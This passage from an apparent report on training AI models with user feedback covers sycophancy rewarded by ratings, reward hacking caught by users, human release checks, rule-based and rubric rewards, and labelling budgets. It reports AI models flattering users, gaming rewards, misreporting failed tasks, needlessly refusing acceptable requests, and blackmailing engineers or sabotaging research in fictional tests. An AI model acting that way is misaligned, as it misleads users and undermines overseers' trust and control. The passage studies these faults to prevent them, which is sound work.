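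This doesn't show that training on ratings caused the behaviour, since many of these users had asked for what they got. But a company that trained on the ratings would reinforce the behaviour. A reward model designed to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers wouldn't reliably prevent this, since such a model sometimes preferred the riskier answer on prompts the researchers generated to test this.

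Asking users again later would catch only some of these cases. Some people who sent messages Claude had drafted for them regretted it at once, and one complained, "it wasn't me". But most of those who had acted on a false belief still held it, so someone other than the user has to judge such conversations. If one in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer would have to read about 3,000 chosen at random for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful case. Concentrating on conversations about relationships and health makes more sense, because Sharma and colleagues found higher rates there.

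### Selection as a hidden reward

A company can create the same incentives without training on any ratings. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* that people mostly publish or keep the answers they like. If the company trains its next model on those answers, the users' choices act as an implicit reward.

Their proof uses REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. It changes a model in proportion to the average of

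reward × the adjustment that makes the answer more likely

Ordinary fine-tuning on kept answers is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for each kept answer and 0 for each discarded one, because the discarded answers drop out of the average. A company that fine-tunes its coding model on edits that users kept is therefore using reinforcement learning to produce edits that users keep, whatever their reasons. The equivalence also holds for answers from earlier versions of the model, if each answer is given an extra weight for how likely the current model is to produce it.

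Corrêa and colleagues tested the process on three kinds of planning puzzle, using a four-billion-parameter Qwen model. After each round, a program discarded the wrong solutions, and the next version trained on the best correct ones from all the rounds so far. Five rounds roughly tripled the number of puzzles solved for two of the kinds and multiplied it by five for the third. The later versions also found much longer solutions.

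The program never accepted a wrong solution, and no group of users could be that accurate. The experiment therefore shows how powerful repeated selection is, but not what users would select for. Corrêa and colleagues warn that the hidden reward could work against safety training and that a bias in selection could grow from one version to the next. Removing thumbs ratings from the reward wouldn't eliminate these risks if the company still trains on answers that users chose to keep.

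### When real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, because it can target any flaw in the data collection or the reward code. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. In a simulator, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas a programmer who needs working code will object, so each attempt at reward hacking in effect alerts the developers to a flaw.

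They add the condition that the reward must truly capture what users want. That requires users to notice the fault, dislike it and respond in a way that the reward records. Users do all three when code crashes immediately. Composer's broken tool calls probably annoyed people too, but Cursor was discarding the evidence. Users of GPT-4o often liked the flattery, and the simulated travellers couldn't see that their booking had failed.

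Cursor's argument is therefore convincing for faults that stop a program from working, but weak for hidden faults such as security flaws. Even a good bug report is only useful if someone reads it. In both of Cursor's examples, the live loop didn't correct itself, and engineers had to change how it calculated the reward.

### Checks by people

In a human check, raters should answer a different question from the one that produced the reward. If a model was trained on what users liked, raters who are asked which answer they like may only repeat the users' mistakes. They could instead judge which answer is more honest, or whether the model did what it said it had done.

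OpenAI's testers gave the right warning, but it was easy to overrule because it was only an impression. Before releasing a model that seems off to testers, a company could ask raters to compare its answers with the previous version's on 300 prompts in which the user is wrong. This would give managers a number to weigh against the A/B test results. The company should decide in advance what result would block the release, because good engagement figures will make any later objection inconvenient.

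People can't check every version of a model that changes every five hours. In the 24 hours that OpenAI needed to restore the old GPT-4o, Cursor could have released four or five new versions. A company that updates its model this often should keep a recent version that people have approved, and be able to restore it within minutes.

The developer should also compare each new version with the approved one, because small changes add up. If each of 144 releases in a month made flattering answers 0.1 percentage points more common, no practical test would detect any single increase. The total increase would be about 14 points, which a few hundred human comparisons could reveal.

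The intervals in the table are rough starting points, and a company should shorten them for products that can do serious harm.

| Warning sign | Human check | How often |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model's win rate is unusually high, or differs widely between users' and internal conversations | Raters compare the new version with the last approved one on at least 300 prompts, without knowing which is which | Before every monthly release, or weekly in a faster loop |
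| Emojis, farewells, questions or another habit suddenly become more or less common | Someone reads 100 affected answers and decides whether the habit suits the conversation | Whenever an automatic count changes sharply |
| The model makes fewer edits, or the company discards more of its training examples | An engineer reads a sample of the avoided tasks and discarded examples | Weekly, and after any change to the reward code |
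| Users approve of a new version but expert testers have doubts | Raters judge honesty on prompts in which the user is wrong, and testers can block the release | Before every major release, and after adding a user signal to the reward |
| Ratings are high in conversations about health, relationships or personal crises | Trained reviewers judge a sample from these topics without seeing the ratings | Monthly |
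| Users are satisfied with tasks whose results they can't see | A reviewer compares the model's claims with tool logs and final outcomes | Weekly for bookings, payments and similar tasks |
| Each release looks fine, but the model has changed a lot since people last approved it | Raters compare the current version with one from three months earlier | Every three months |

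## Which manual rules and fixed datasets remain

Cursor and Meta train on new feedback in every cycle, but they still depend on rules that people wrote and on data that doesn't come from current users. Cursor's engineers fixed the broken tool calls by rewriting the code that scored them, and Meta responded to the failure of version 12 partly by adjusting its rating guidelines.

| Job | Meta's chatbot characters | Cursor's live loop | Could live feedback do it? |
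|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the reward | Rating guidelines, definitions of user signals | Code that turns users' responses into rewards | Partly, but someone has to choose the goal |
| Limiting the reward | KL penalty, penalty for long answers, 65% ceiling on win rates | Broken tool calls count as failures | Only for faults that users notice and dislike |
| Selecting data | Privacy and safety filters, caps, a linter for repeated phrases | A preference for reactions to the current version | Partly, but not for privacy |
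| Preserving general abilities | Llama 3.1 fine-tuning and preference data | Earlier training in simulated coding environments | Only for abilities that users often call on |
| Deciding on a release | Automatic tests, rule-based counts, attempts to provoke unsafe answers | Fixed test suites, including the company's own CursorBench | Partly, once some users have the new version |

### Defining and limiting the reward

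Someone has to decide which user behaviour counts as a good sign. When Meta trained a model to predict whether users would continue a conversation, it counted only replies within ten minutes, so a user who replied after 11 minutes was treated the same as one who never came back. A company could use later behaviour to make some of these choices, for example by giving more weight to signals that predict whether users stay. But someone would still have to decide that keeping users is the goal.

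More feedback of the same kind wouldn't correct a badly chosen signal. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that users often gave no thumbs up when a character asked a clarifying question, then gave one to the final answer. A model trained to earn thumbs up would therefore learn to ask too few questions and say too much. The share of positive reactions also varied with the type of conversation, such as romantic role-play or requests for pictures, so a reward model could predict reactions from the type alone, without judging the answer.

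Feedback can't replace the KL penalty or the ceiling on win rates, because they exist to limit how hard the model trains on feedback. Other limits target one known fault. Meta's model sometimes repeated itself until it ran out of space, so the team penalized long answers during reinforcement learning. Together with two other fixes, this cut the rate of such loops in live traffic by 57.8%. Users presumably hate endless answers, and their feedback would eventually have taught the model to stop, but a program can already detect long answers by counting words. A manual rule makes sense when a fault is easy to define and almost always bad.

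### Selecting data and preserving abilities

Meta requires at least 10% of its sampled conversations to be first turns, because first impressions matter, and limits each character to 3% of the sample. If one character attracted 20% of the traffic, a sample of 10,000 conversations would contain 2,000 of its chats without the limit and at most 300 with it. Live feedback can't easily correct this imbalance, because popular characters generate most of the feedback. The team also filters pairs of answers by how much they differ in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model doesn't learn to judge by those features.

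Its linter, a program that scans text for specific faults, removes overused phrases and repairs formatting. "OMG" had appeared in 4.1% of answers and "mind blown" in 3.2%. The linter cleans the fine-tuning data and the stored conversations that the model continues during reinforcement learning. It reduced repetitive phrases in live traffic by 60%.

Cleaning the conversations matters because a model copies the style of earlier turns. In one experiment, Meta hid all emojis from the reward model, but the average number per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The reward model may still have favoured the cheerful wording that goes with emojis. But Meta's explanation is that the policy was copying earlier turns, and if so, better feedback on the answers wouldn't have removed the cause.

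Privacy filters have to stay for a different reason. Users can't teach a company which personal details to leave out of training until it has trained on some of them, which is the harm the filters are meant to prevent.

Fixed data is most useful for abilities that a product's users rarely need. People who chat with an AI character seldom ask for a proof, so their feedback provides almost no information about mathematical ability. Meta therefore mixes Llama 3.1's original training data into both fine-tuning and DPO. The score on MATH, a set of competition problems, still fell from 68.0% for the original Llama model to 50.5% for version 7. Meta didn't publish a comparison without the old data, so nobody outside the company knows how much it helped. Cursor's users regularly use its model's main skill, so its live loop probably needs less fixed data.

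Fixed tests also make releases comparable. Because every version gets the same questions, a change in the score can't come from a change in who used the system that week. A/B tests can replace fixed tests for part of the release decision, but they are a poor way to check for dangerous advice because some users have to be exposed to the new version first.

### From coded checks to written criteria

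A conventional program can count emojis, but it can't reliably tell whether a refusal is judgmental. A language model often can, so developers now write many rules in ordinary language and have a model apply them.

OpenAI published an early version of this method in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI wanted to avoid collecting new labels whenever safety guidelines changed or raters misunderstood them. In one experiment, some raters comparing answers to people at risk of self-harm had favoured those that gave a US hotline number, which is useless to someone in another country.

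The team broke its guidelines into yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology". A language model estimated the probability that each was true, and a simple formula added the results to the reward model's score:

total reward = reward model's score + w₁ × P(statement 1) + w₂ × P(statement 2) + …

Researchers labelled 518 answers by hand to refine the grader's instructions. They fitted the weights to model-written answers that the rules had already ranked. Changing a rule required a new instruction and a few minutes of refitting the weights on a laptop.

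In a human evaluation, the model trained this way avoided unsafe content 97.3% of the time and answered 97.0% of acceptable requests. A model trained on human safety labels never produced unsafe content but answered only 84.7% of acceptable requests. Their combined scores were 97.1 and 91.7. However, a model with no safety training scored 95.8, so the rules' advantage over human labels came mostly from the human-label model's needless refusals. Those refusals may reflect a badly balanced dataset more than a weakness of human labels. An earlier version had refused every acceptable request in the test, because too few of its comparisons ranked a helpful answer above a needless refusal. Mu and colleagues also warn that rules are harder to write for subjective tasks, such as judging an essay.

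### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric can cover more of what makes an answer good, especially if each prompt has its own. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write a separate list of criteria for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. The lists averaged seven or eight criteria.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a man with severe acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, should get in the first four hours. In the reference answer, a full correction is 780 mEq (a unit of chemical quantity), but the recommended initial dose is only about 150 mEq because correcting too quickly is risky. The table lists the criteria and their weights from the experiments.

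| Criterion | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the calculation | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's data correctly | Important | 0.7 |
| Interprets the base deficit, a measure of the acidosis | Optional | 0.3 |
| Doesn't overlook the risk of overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 |

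An AI judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

Suppose one answer recommends 150 mEq, explains why and warns about overcorrection, but shows no calculation. It earns 2.6 of 5.3 points, or 0.49. Another answer does the calculation perfectly but makes the dangerous recommendation to give all 780 mEq at once. If the judge accepts the formula, the calculation and the patient's data, this answer earns 2.4 points, or 0.45, almost as much as the safe one.

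In a second version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10. This avoids fixed weights and lets the judge treat a dangerous dose as decisive. It also gave the best results overall.

The team trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, which wrote 16 answers to each question, and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The best version beat training on the judge's scores without a rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The HealthBench result probably overstates the method's benefit, because that test also used rubrics and the same judge. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more convincing because multiple-choice questions have right answers.

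A single generic rubric for every question did worse, so the method needs many criteria. The medical set alone has about 155,000, which would take more than 5,000 hours to write by hand at two minutes each. To test whether people have to write them, Gunjal and colleagues trained a model on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others.

| What the judge received besides the question and answer | HealthBench score |
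|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that doctors wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A model's rubrics were about as useful as the doctors' own when it had a reference answer, but without one they were barely better than showing the judge the reference answer. Experts therefore don't have to write the criteria, but the method still relies on a fixed set of good answers from experts or stronger models.

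Removing the pitfalls from the rubrics made no difference to the score. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are bad at predicting which mistakes matter, and that predicting them well often takes human intuition and expertise. A deployed product could help because its users run into real mistakes. Someone could turn a confirmed complaint into a new criterion the same day, without first collecting thousands of comparisons.

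Rubrics can also supplement automatic checks. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of these methods, a rubric in mathematics can penalise faulty reasoning that a check of the final answer would miss.

### Fewer rules, broader principles

OpenAI has moved away from detailed instructions for general behaviour. Its Model Spec is a public description of how its models should behave. In October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

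The revision removed most of the detailed guidance on style. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI reasons that the right style depends on the person, language and culture, and that users' feedback and context show what it is. But the company kept a firmer rule on objectivity. Users can explicitly ask for a particular point of view, but the model shouldn't adopt one based on a guess about what they want to hear. This division seems right, given that users rewarded GPT-4o's flattery.

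Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* compares the two versions and finds the absolute prohibitions unchanged and the order of authority among OpenAI, developers and users essentially the same. He also objects that some of the deleted "style" guidance, such as an instruction to love humanity, was never about style. The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and the company admits that its current models don't fully do so. The document gives no indication of how much of the training reward comes from these principles.

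Anthropic has published more direct evidence that written principles work as training material. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional tests in which older Claude models sometimes blackmailed engineers or sabotaged research. Training a model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples (about 85 million tokens) reduced it to about 1%.

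A much smaller dataset of 3 million tokens, in which Claude advised users facing ethical dilemmas, did equally well. The model trained on it also did better on a broader audit, whereas training on scenarios like the tests hadn't improved such audits. The most important step in making the dataset was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

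Principles can also affect what a model learns from later training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a written specification before fine-tuning them. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed. A company might therefore get different results from the same user feedback by changing the principles it teaches the model first.

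These are still fixed datasets, but a model wrote them, so a company can regenerate them when its principles change. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods aren't a substitute for good reinforcement learning. They don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encourage cheating.

### Can a loop do without rules and fixed data?

Neither Meta's loop nor Cursor's shows that continuous training can work without any manual rules or fixed data. Cursor comes closest, since its users' reactions supply the live reward and Jackson and colleagues describe no paid raters. But engineers wrote the code that defines the reward, fixed tests can block a release, and the model had learned to program before live training began. Even if filters and tests are ignored and only the rules that supply the training signal are counted, Cursor still relies on a manual rule, because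 its decision to count a broken tool call as a failure is part of that signal.

The weak claim is that neither rules nor fixed data are the main source of the training signal. Meta's system supports this for conversation quality, since its main reward comes from comparisons that raters keep supplying. Cursor's probably does too, although the company hasn't published its reward formula, which could contain fixed terms of any size. The claim applies only to changes between releases, because most of either model's abilities come from earlier training on other data.

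The weak claim is much less plausible for safety. In one experiment, Mu and colleagues took the entire reward on safety-related prompts from the written rules, and the only drawback they report is slightly more needless refusals. Meta also trains on separate safety data and takes its safety standards from Llama 3.1. Users sometimes reward answers that a company shouldn't give, so the company has to decide what to refuse before it looks at their reactions.

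## What labels cost, and a worked annual budget

Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs from about $1 to over $10, while a label from an AI judge costs less than a cent. Human labels therefore cost at least 100 times as much as AI labels, up from about 11 times in Lee and colleagues' estimate, which used 2023 prices. Lambert's AI price is for GPT-4o, an older model, and a judge reading an hour of a coding agent's work will cost more than one comparing two short answers.

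Human prices vary because raters' pay varies and because some labels take far longer than others. Many companies also buy labels through a vendor, which recruits and pays the raters and keeps part of the customer's payment as its margin. A company can estimate its own price as

price per label = hourly pay × (minutes per label ÷ 60) ÷ (1 − vendor's margin)

Suppose the labelling vendor's margin is one-third of the price it charges. A general rater who earns $20 an hour and takes four minutes per comparison then costs the AI company $2 per label. A doctor who earns $180 an hour and takes 15 minutes costs $67.50 per label.

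### What raters earn

Simple tasks pay $12 to $25 an hour and the average AI trainer earns $31, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* (in Swedish, September 2026). Specialists earn much more. Mercor, a large vendor of expert work, was offering lawyers $60 to $150 an hour and doctors $110 to $250. In October, recruiters were advertising up to $400 for civil rights attorneys and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The title of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) suggests that a few people earn even more.

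Recruiters quote the highest rates to attract applicants, so those rates are a poor basis for a budget. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from AITraining.jobs, is more useful because it gives the median hourly rate each labelling platform advertises. The table shows the lowest and highest of these medians in early December 2026. The last column converts them into the price of a label that takes ten minutes, again with a margin of one-third.

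| Field | Lowest-paying platform | Highest-paying platform | Price of a ten-minute label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | $20 an hour | $141 an hour | $5 to $35 |
| Medicine and nursing | $37 an hour | $180 an hour | $9 to $45 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 an hour | $180 an hour | $4.50 to $45 |
| Software and IT | $30 an hour | $110 an hour | $7.50 to $27.50 |

Some of the gap exists because the platforms hire in different countries, but a large gap remains among roles open to US residents. For law, medicine and finance together, Surge AI advertised a median of $300 an hour and Volga Partners $24. The platforms are probably looking for different people to do different work, so a company needs a quote for its own task and can't budget from a field's name alone.

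Expert pay seems to have risen during 2026. Mercor's website listed an average of $86 an hour in January (Fortune, 2026) and $111 by September. Some of that 29% increase may come from a shift towards more specialised work rather than higher pay for the same job. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says AI labs want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply. As a vendor, he has an interest in saying so, but Lambert also advises booking mathematics and coding raters weeks ahead.

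Raters sometimes earn less than advertised. Dagens PS cites a report by the Finnish broadcaster Yle about a company that offered Swedish-speaking labellers €26 an hour or more, while workers on LinkedIn described earning as little as €3. Raters paid that little have good reason to rush, so a company should ask its vendor what the raters actually earn.

### What the vendor keeps

Mercor's finances offer a rare look at the gap between what customers pay and what contractors receive. According to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, the company had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies 2025 revenue of about $360 million. A Chinese summary of the same report, 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026), adds that about two-thirds of revenue goes to contractors.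 Mercor's gross margin was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026.

These figures fit with Mercor's statement elsewhere that it pays its experts $4 million a day. In June its revenue was running at $2 billion a year, and two-thirds of that is about $3.7 million a day. The split has changed little since the company's first deal, in which an engineer received roughly 70% of the client's payment, according to Fortune (2025).

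With a margin of one-third, a customer pays $150 for work that earns the rater $100. The other $50 has to cover profit and the work of recruiting, screening and supervising raters, much of which is automated. PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) reports that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries. A company that recruits its own raters can avoid the margin but has to screen and supervise them itself.

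Raters need supervision because they may use AI to do their work. Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software and has caught some using AI to critique the AI, a spokeswoman says in Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. A customer could pay $10 for a judgment that a model would have provided for a cent, and wrongly believe that it had an independent human check.

Mercor expects its gross margin to reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. If the increase came entirely from higher prices, with raters' pay unchanged, customers would pay $185 in 2027 and $227 in 2030 for work that earns raters $100. But Mercor attributes the forecast to growth and a changing mix of business, which needn't make labels more expensive.

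The terms of a contract can matter as much as the price. Lambert describes a typical contract for preference data as six weeks of weekly deliveries, and says a contract of about $500,000 is small. At $2 a label, a contract that size buys about 250,000 labels. The customer and vendor spend the first weeks agreeing on what good labels look like, so the customer often has to throw out more of the early batches. Vendors also tend to prioritize large or famous customers.

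A fixed contract can hinder continuous training. Lambert recalls in Interconnects' *Futures of the data foundry business model* that when Hugging Face bought preference data under such a contract, its team spent the final weeks still collecting labels on answers from models it had little confidence in. A company that needs on-policy data should negotiate the right to pause deliveries or switch to a newer model, and it should have a second vendor. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security incident in March 2026 and hadn't resumed it by July, according to 茄子. A similar break would leave a company that trains monthly and relies on one vendor without new labels for several cycles.

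### A market for more than preferences

By November 2026, Mercor's gross sales had reached $250 million a month, or $3 billion a year, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. Besides labelling preferences, Mercor's experts write tests and rubrics, invent difficult medical and legal problems, and caption videos, so dividing annual sales by $10 a label, which gives 300 million, would not show how many preference labels companies buy from Mercor. CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026) describes plans to help train and test agents on professional tasks.

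Some of these jobs are large projects. In Mercor's *Civil Rights Attorney*, a job listing, the company offers $1,750 to $2,150 per task to a lawyer who can build a realistic digital workspace, complete with case notes, pleadings and email threads. At $2,000, one workspace costs as much as 1,000 preference labels at $2 each, even before Mercor adds its margin. (The site that carries the listing shows the same range as an hourly rate, which is another reason to be careful with headlines about pay.)

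Mercor's growth is good evidence that cheap AI judgments haven't ended the demand for human expertise, but it doesn't show that companies are buying more comparisons. In his older Interconnects article, Lambert divides human data into instructions, preferences and evaluations. He notes that leading developers already needed fewer human-written instructions by the time of Llama 3.1, because models had become better at writing them. Developers may also come to need fewer human preferences for easy questions. Mercor itself has bought Deeptune, which builds simulated software environments where a model can learn from whether it completes a task.

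AI model developers supplied about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026. A small company that wants a few thousand legal or medical labels is therefore competing with some of the best-funded companies in the world for experts. It may do better on a platform such as Prolific, where it can recruit people directly. Prolific tells lawyers that researchers tend to pay them up to $150 an hour for AI tasks.

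### Do labels cost more than computing power?

Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimated that data labelling in 2024 cost about 3.1 times as much as the computing power for the final training runs of leading models. They compared the total estimated revenue of labelling companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox with the cost of training models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1.

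A seemingly opposite view, associated with Ryan Greenblatt, is that research and experiments cost an AI lab much more than human data does. The two views are compatible because Zhu and Kang compare the cost of human data only with that of the final training run, which produces the released model. They state that they left out earlier research and the cost of building data centres.

The excluded research is expensive. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went to final training runs and the rest to experiments, synthetic data and other research. Epoch AI has found that other labs also use most of their research computing for work other than final runs.

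Suppose a lab spends $100 million on final training runs. By Zhu and Kang's ratio, it would spend $310 million on labelling. But if final runs account for a tenth of its spending on research computing, as at OpenAI, that computing costs $1 billion in total, and labelling costs less than a third as much. Including researchers' salaries would make labelling's share of the budget smaller still.

OpenAI's spending also suggests that labelling is a small share of research costs. The company spent roughly $19 billion on research and development in 2025, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). Mercor's revenue from all its customers that year was less than 2% of that amount, and Scale AI expected sales of $2 billion. Even if OpenAI had been the only customer of both companies, their combined revenue would have been about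 12% of its research spending. This estimate excludes Surge AI and OpenAI's own staff, but they would have to be very expensive to reverse the conclusion.

The ratio of 3.1 is also rough because its two figures cover different things. The labelling companies' revenue came from all their customers and all kinds of work, but the computing figure covers only a selection of models, which makes labelling look more expensive relative to computing. Revenue also leaves out any raters whom AI companies employ directly, which makes labelling look cheaper.

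Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew by a factor of 88 from 2023 to 2024, compared with 1.3 for computing. They attribute most of the growth in labelling costs to Mercor, which was then much smaller than Scale AI. A company that small could dominate an average of the companies' growth rates but not the growth of their total revenue, so the factor of 88 probably doesn't describe the whole market.

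Their ratio is more relevant to a company that adapts an existing model than to a frontier lab. One of their examples, SkyRL-SQL, used $360 of computing to train a model to turn questions into database queries. Zhu and Kang estimate that the 600 training examples cost about $60,000, or 167 times as much, assuming $100 per example. Even at $10 per example, the data would have cost 17 times as much as the computing.

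The same assumption is less reliable in the other example, MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model that cost about $500,000 in computing to train. At $100 each, its 140,000 training samples would have cost $14 million if people had produced them all, but MiniMax didn't publish what it paid for them.

### The annual budget

A company that has chosen its cycle and its human checks can estimate its yearly bill with a simple formula:

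annual cost = cycles × (training labels + evaluation items × raters per item) × price per label + cost of AI judgments + fixed staff costs

Training labels and evaluation items are counted per cycle, and the last two terms are yearly totals. Each evaluation item needs several raters, while a training label usually needs only one.

The table applies the formula to three imaginary products and excludes staff costs. The volumes are invented, and the prices are assumptions within Lambert's range. Case B's monthly cycle resembles Meta's, and case C releases new versions as often as Cursor did in March 2026.

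| | A: specialist assistant | B: consumer chat | C: coding assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycles a year | 4 | 12 | 52 weekly audits |
| Training labels per cycle | 2,000 | 20,000 | None, because it trains on user signals |
| Evaluation labels per cycle | 500 items × 3 raters | 2,000 items × 3 raters | 500 items × 3 raters |
| Price per human label | $10 | $2 | $10 |
| AI judgments per cycle | None | 200,000 at $0.01 | None |
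| Annual cost | $140,000 | $648,000 | $780,000 |

In case A, the company buys 3,500 labels per cycle, or 14,000 a year. The least realistic assumption is the price of $10 per label. If the vendor's margin is one-third, $10 pays for only four minutes of work by a specialist who earns $100 an hour, and a lawyer can't properly compare two long memos in that time. At 15 minutes per label, each would cost $37.50 and the annual bill would be $525,000.

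The company could reduce this cost by asking lawyers only about the law and paying general raters to judge clarity and tone. It may also struggle to interest a large vendor, since its original annual budget is less than a third of what Lambert calls a small contract.

Case B needs 26,000 human labels a month, which cost $624,000 a year. The AI judgments, which the company might use to screen new versions, add only $24,000, although there are nearly eight times as many of them.

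In case C, users' reactions supply the training signal, so the company pays people only to check the result. Each check costs $15,000. At one release every five hours, the company ships 1,752 versions a year, and checking them all would cost $26.3 million. Checking one version a week would cost $780,000 a year.

The extra $25.5 million would buy very little, because a sample of 500 items can rarely detect the effect of a single five-hour update. A weekly audit covers about 34 releases at once, but a serious fault that the automatic tests missed could affect users for up to a week before anyone checked.

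The price in case C is also optimistic. A programmer who earns $110 an hour and spends half an hour reviewing two attempts at a long task costs $82.50 per label. Weekly audits would then cost $6.4 million a year and take 39,000 hours, or about 20 people working full time. Monthly audits would cost about $1.5 million a year. As coding agents take on longer tasks, the company will probably have to review fewer of them and choose those where a mistake would do the most harm.

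### Moving training labels to an AI judge

Case B offers the largest saving because the company buys so many training labels. Suppose an AI judge supplies 90% of them and the company keeps all of its human evaluation.

| Annual cost in case B | Raters give all training labels | An AI judge gives 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Training labels from raters | $480,000 | $48,000 |
| Evaluation labels from raters | $144,000 | $144,000 |
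| AI judgments | $24,000 | $26,000 |
| Total | $648,000 | $218,000 |

Moving 216,000 labels from raters to the AI judge cuts the bill by about two-thirds, because those labels cost $432,000 from raters but only about $2,000 from the judge. Evaluation's share of the total rises from 22% to 66%, making it the largest item.

The 90% figure is invented, and nobody has shown that it's safe for a real product. The routing experiment by Xu and colleagues used even fewer human labels, but a model trained on the full dataset had already corrected those labels. If the company needed raters for 30% of training labels instead of 10%, it would pay $314,000, still less than half the original bill. It can therefore afford to start with a larger human share and reduce it only while the results don't get worse.

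Evaluation is a poor place to cut, even once it is the largest expense. Halving the number of items evaluated would save $72,000 a year, but the margin of error on each release would grow from about 2.2 points to 3.1. More importantly, most of the company's training signal now comes from a judge whose mistakes only people can find, so human checks matter more than they did before.

A safer way to save money would be to have the AI judge label 10,000 evaluation comparisons, then use the human labels to correct the win rate estimated from the judge's labels. If the judge disagreed with the raters 10% of the time, as in the earlier example, about 970 human-rated items would give the same precision as 2,000 without the judge, saving roughly $74,000 a year. At 25% disagreement, there would be no saving.

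### Price, cadence and label efficiency

The next table varies one assumption at a time in case B.

| Change | Raters give all training labels | An AI judge gives 90% |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $648,000 | $218,000 |
| Human labels cost $1 | $336,000 | $122,000 |
| Human labels cost $10 | $3,144,000 | $986,000 |
| AI judgments cost $0.10 | $864,000 | $454,000 |
| Weekly cycles, with the same labels in every cycle | $2,808,000 | $945,000 |
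| Weekly cycles, with the same training labels per year | $1,208,000 | $778,000 |
| Half as many training labels | $408,000 | $193,000 |
| One-tenth as many training labels | $216,000 | $173,000 |

The price per label has the largest effect because it applies to every human label, and a company may not know it accurately until raters have tried the task. A trial with 100 comparisons would show how long each one takes. If raters need eight minutes instead of four, the cost of human labels doubles, whatever hourly rate the vendor quoted.

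At ten cents each, AI judgments would make up more than half of the reduced bill. A company could use a cheap judge for routine screening and a more expensive one only for the comparisons that decide a release.

The cost of updating more often depends on whether the company buys new training labels for each cycle. If every cycle needs 20,000 new labels, going from monthly to weekly cycles multiplies the bill by more than four. If the company spreads the same yearly total over more cycles, the bill doesn't quite double, and most of the increase comes from evaluation. If it also bought human evaluations monthly while updating weekly, as case C does on a shorter timescale, the extra updates would add almost nothing to the cost of human labels.

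Choosing more informative comparisons could greatly reduce the number of training labels, but the savings overlap with those from an AI judge. Asghari and colleagues measured a tenfold gain in label efficiency with simulated raters. A gain of that size would cut the bill in case B to $216,000, almost the same as using the AI judge alone. Doing both would cut it only to $173,000, because evaluation still costs $144,000. The company should try whichever is easier first. For many companies that will be the AI judge, since choosing comparisons well may require software that updates the model while raters wait.

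Wasted labels raise the bill. If the company has to discard a third of its training labels for poor quality, it needs to buy 30,000 to get 20,000 usable ones. The original bill in case B then rises from $648,000 to $888,000. Lambert thinks buyers probably waste millions of dollars on preference data that never reaches a final model, so a budget with no allowance for waste is too low.

### Staff and computing

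The three totals leave out the people who write the rating guidelines, deal with the vendor, investigate disagreements and maintain the training code. If this work takes two employees who each cost the company $200,000 a year (another invented figure), staff would cost $400,000, nearly three times as much as the labels in case A. A small company might save more by simplifying its process than by negotiating a lower price per label.

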